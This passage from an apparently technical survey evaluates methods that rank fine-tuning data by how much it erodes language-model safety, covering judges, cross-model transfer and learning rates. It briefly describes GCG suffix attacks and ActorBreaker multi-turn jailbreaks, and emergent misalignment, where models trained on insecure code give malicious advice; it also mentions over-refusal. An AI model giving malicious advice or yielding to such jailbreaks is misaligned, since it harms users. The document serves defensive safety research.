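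The Safety Score comes from the same reward model that Wang and colleagues used as a rival ranker. This could favour the reward model's rankings, because the judge and the ranker measure harm the same way. It didn't help much here, since those rankings were monotone in only one of six settings on the Safety Score. Even so, a tester should use a judge that wasn't used to produce the rankings.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared two judges on models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Llama Guard 3 classified whether each answer was harmful, and SORRY-Bench's own judge classified whether it complied with the request. The two measures did not agree well, even though these models wrote ordinary prose. For models that had learned to answer in single letters or words, the harm measured by Llama Guard rose with perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under another language model. If a model trained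 on a bin has high perplexity and a high ASR, it may be broken rather than dangerous, so someone should read its answers.

Judges often agree on large differences but disagree on small ones. Wu, Qi and colleagues, who built the version of DataShield that combines several models, had GPT-4o judge their main results and then repeated the judging with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Phi-3-medium and Alpaca, GPT-4o's judgments gave an ASR on HEx-PHI of 26.3% after filtering with LARF and 25.1% after filtering with SOT, a rival method. Gemini's judgments reversed the order, with LARF at 24.9% and SOT at 26.5%. DataShield's ASR was much lower under both judges, at 17.2% with GPT-4o and 16.2% with Gemini.

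*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) compared nearly 20 ways of measuring harmfulness and found that ROUGE and METEOR, two old formulas that count the words an answer shares with a reference text, beat more expensive, widely used language-model judges. Fraser and colleagues (cited by Vishnubhotla and colleagues) found that measured safety also depends substantially on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

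The measure should match the harm a team is worried about. Plain requests are too easy a test if the concern is determined attackers. Reddy and colleagues attacked their models with GCG, which adds strings of text to a request, and with ActorBreaker, which approaches a harmful request through several innocent-looking questions. Against Llama 3.1 8B trained on all of Tulu 3, 11.7% of the GCG attacks and 41.7% of the ActorBreaker attacks succeeded. Filtering the data lowered both rates on all four models, by 5 to 11 points for GCG but only 3 to 7 for ActorBreaker. Reddy and colleagues also counted how often each model refused harmless requests, which is useful to report alongside any ASR because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

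### Rankings borrowed from another model

Scoring data on a small model and reusing the ranking for a larger one saves a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues tested whether rankings transfer between models with SQSD (Beaver) by training the target model on fifths of a ranking made with a different model. The table gives ASRs (%) on CategoricalHarmfulQA.

| Scored with | Trained | Data | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
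|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 42.55 | 27.27 | 6.55 | 3.82 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 79.64 | 71.09 | 33.64 | 28.36 | 28.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Dolly | 55.09 | 22.18 | 9.82 | 9.82 | 7.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Dolly | 28.91 | 9.82 | 8.00 | 2.55 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, all weights | Dolly | 10.73 | 7.82 | 5.27 | 3.82 | 2.55 |

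All five curves are marked as monotone, including the 14B model's, where S3 and S4 tie. A tie counts as monotone, but it doesn't support treating S4 as safer than S3.

The second row has a tick, but the borrowed ranking was much worse than Llama 3.1's own at identifying low-risk data in Dolly. Both rankings found very damaging examples, with almost the same ASR for S1 (79.82% with Llama's own ranking). But Llama's own S4 and S5 led to ASRs of 5.27% and 4.73%, while the borrowed S4 and S5 both led to about 28%. A team that used the borrowed ranking to pick data to accept unread would get a model with more than five times the ASR it would get using Llama's own. In the other direction, Llama's ranking of Alpaca worked about as well for Qwen3-8B as Qwen's own. Each direction was tried on only one dataset, so the difference could come from the data as well as the models.

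The examples that hidden-state scores rank as riskiest overlap only partly between models. Wu, Qi and colleagues compared the riskiest fifths chosen by Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2. The average overlap (examples in both selections divided by examples in either) was 0.51 on Alpaca and 0.42 on Dolly. This means that two models share about 68% of their picks on Alpaca and 59% on Dolly, compared with 20% by chance. Yet the average Spearman correlation the paper reports at this cut-off is 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly. So a score computed with another model may be good enough for deleting a fifth of the data but much less reliable for picking the worst 100 examples.

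Their removal tests on Dolly suggest that a model's own scores usually work better. Phi-3-medium's ASR on HEx-PHI was 38.6% when Bi-Anchor used borrowed scores to choose a fifth of the data to delete, and 21.5% when it used Phi-3-medium's own scores. For Gemma 3 12B, the borrowed scores did better, at 12.2% against 19.8%. They address this by averaging the scores of several models, and most of the benefit came from the first three.

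Evidence from pre-training is more encouraging about whether rankings hold across model sizes. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained small and large models on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. Losses from models with 57 million parameters put the datasets in mostly the same order as losses from models with 760 million, using 175 times less compute. With 40-million-parameter models, agreement was poor on two of the test sets. The paper measured loss on ordinary text and questions, so it is still unclear whether refusals follow the same pattern.

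### When the score uses another model's answers

Reddy and colleagues found a much worse failure of transfer while studying emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, to become harmful in unrelated ways, such as giving malicious advice. To test whether gradients could connect the code to the later harm, they scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how well each example's gradient matched those of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers to questions that were not about code.

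They summarised the result with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. A score that separates the two no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

| Model computing the gradients | Its own harmful answers | The other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.832 |
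| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Mistral Small 24B, before fine-tuning | 0.431 | 0.502 |

When the fine-tuned Qwen model used Mistral's answers as the reference, it ranked the secure example higher in about three pairs out of four. A team that deleted the top-ranked examples would have deleted mostly secure code. Mistral's ranking was only slightly worse when it used Qwen's answers, so a test of transfer in one direction is weak evidence about transfer in the other.

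These results are compatible with SQSD's because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues computed the whole score inside one model and then reused the finished ranking. Reddy and colleagues combined one model's gradients with another's answers, and measured how well the score separates two kinds of code without training on the ranked examples. Mixing sources can also work, since the reference answers behind SafeTulu came from a public dataset and the filter still helped three model families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general harm is less direct, and so depends more on the particular model. It is safest to rerun the test whenever the reference answers change, even if the scoring model is the same.

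### Learning rate

SQSD's curve for Qwen3-8B and Dolly stayed monotone at every learning rate Wang and colleagues tried, even at a fifth of the usual rate, where S1's ASR was only 13.9%. Weak training flattens any ranker's curve, because a model that has barely changed still refuses what it refused before.

The full fine-tuning test, in the last row of the transfer table, used a tenth of the usual learning rate. The 8-point spread between the two end bins is 5.5 times its standard error from the choice of questions, so those bins clearly differ on those runs. But none of the four gaps between neighbouring bins reaches two standard errors, so the tick in this row is much weaker evidence than a tick for a curve that falls from 71% to 3%.

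Very strong training can also flatten a curve. Guan and colleagues found that the harm from their selected examples rose as the learning rate increased above $5\times10^{-5}$, then levelled off. If every bin reaches that plateau, there are no differences in harm for the ranking to predict.

The learning rate can also change the true order. The Taylor argument behind gradient scores keeps only the first term. With the next term included, one training step lowers the loss on a harmful answer by about

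$$\eta\,a-\tfrac12\,\eta^2 c,$$

where $a$ is the inner product of the training gradient and the harmful answer's gradient, and $c$ is the curvature of the harmful answer's loss along the training gradient. Suppose $a=3$ and $c=40$ for one example, and $a=2$ and $c=10$ for another. At $\eta=0.01$, the falls are 0.028 and 0.0195, so the first example is riskier. At $\eta=0.1$, they are 0.10 and 0.15, and the second is. The order switches at a rate of about 0.067.

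Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, use this argument to explain a reversal in dataset rankings during pre-training. They trained 125-million-parameter models on a public web dataset and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one common learning rate, but the ranking flipped at a slightly higher one. Of the settings they varied, including batch size and weight decay, the learning rate affected the order of datasets most. They recommend training the small models at a tiny learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small models' results and those of carefully tuned billion-parameter models to over 0.95.

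That remedy doesn't carry over directly to safety tests. The experiments behind it measured loss, which registers even a slight change in the model, while the attack success rate hardly moves until the model starts giving different answers. A tester could train on each bin at a tiny learning rate and measure the loss on a fixed set of harmful answers, but would still need to check that the bins with the lowest loss also produce the most harmful models at the learning rate the team will use.

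Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for choosing the rate and other settings that make the model good at its fine-tuning task. In their experiments, accuracy usually kept rising over five passes through the training data, while harm generally rose in the first one or two and then fell. A ranker's test results could therefore depend on whether the model was trained for two passes or five.

### What to vary first

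Suppose a team has run one graded test with five bins and three seeds, which is 15 training runs, and has a limited budget left. A sensible order is:

1. Give the saved models a second list of requests, and have a second judge mark all the answers. This takes no training.
2. Test checkpoints saved after each pass, which shows whether the verdict depends on when training stops.
3. Repeat the test at another learning rate, ideally one at the other end of the range the team might use.
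4. Train a second model family on the bins. If the team plans to reuse one ranking for every model, it should test that ranking and not compute a new one.
5. Move to a larger model last, and if money is short, train only on the bins next to the team's cut-offs.

If the team will score new data, a test on a second dataset should come before step 4. Step 3, step 4 and the second dataset each add 15 runs, bringing the whole programme to 60 runs before any larger model is tested. Testing every combination of two learning rates, two models and two datasets would take 120 runs.

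Changing one factor at a time can miss a failure that appears only when two factors change together. On CategoricalHarmfulQA, SQSD (Aegis) gave a monotone curve for Qwen3-8B with Alpaca. The curve stayed monotone when only the model changed to Llama 3.1 and when only the dataset changed to Dolly. But when both changed, S3 produced 15 points more harm than S2. If a team can test only one more setting, it should choose the combination it will use or, failing that, the one furthest from the original test.

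A ranking that holds only in some settings can still be useful, provided the report identifies them. For each setting, the report should list the ASR of every bin, the spread, the largest rise, the recipe, the list of requests and the judge. It should also identify the settings the tester chose in advance and mark untested combinations. For SQSD (Aegis), the report could state that the curve was monotone on CategoricalHarmfulQA in five of six combinations of model and dataset, using LoRA for ten passes at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. In the sixth, Llama 3.1 with Dolly, S3 did 14 to 26 points more harm than S2 on all three lists. The average $\tau$ on CategoricalHarmfulQA is still 0.97, so a team about to train Llama 3.1 on Dolly would not learn of this failure from the average alone.
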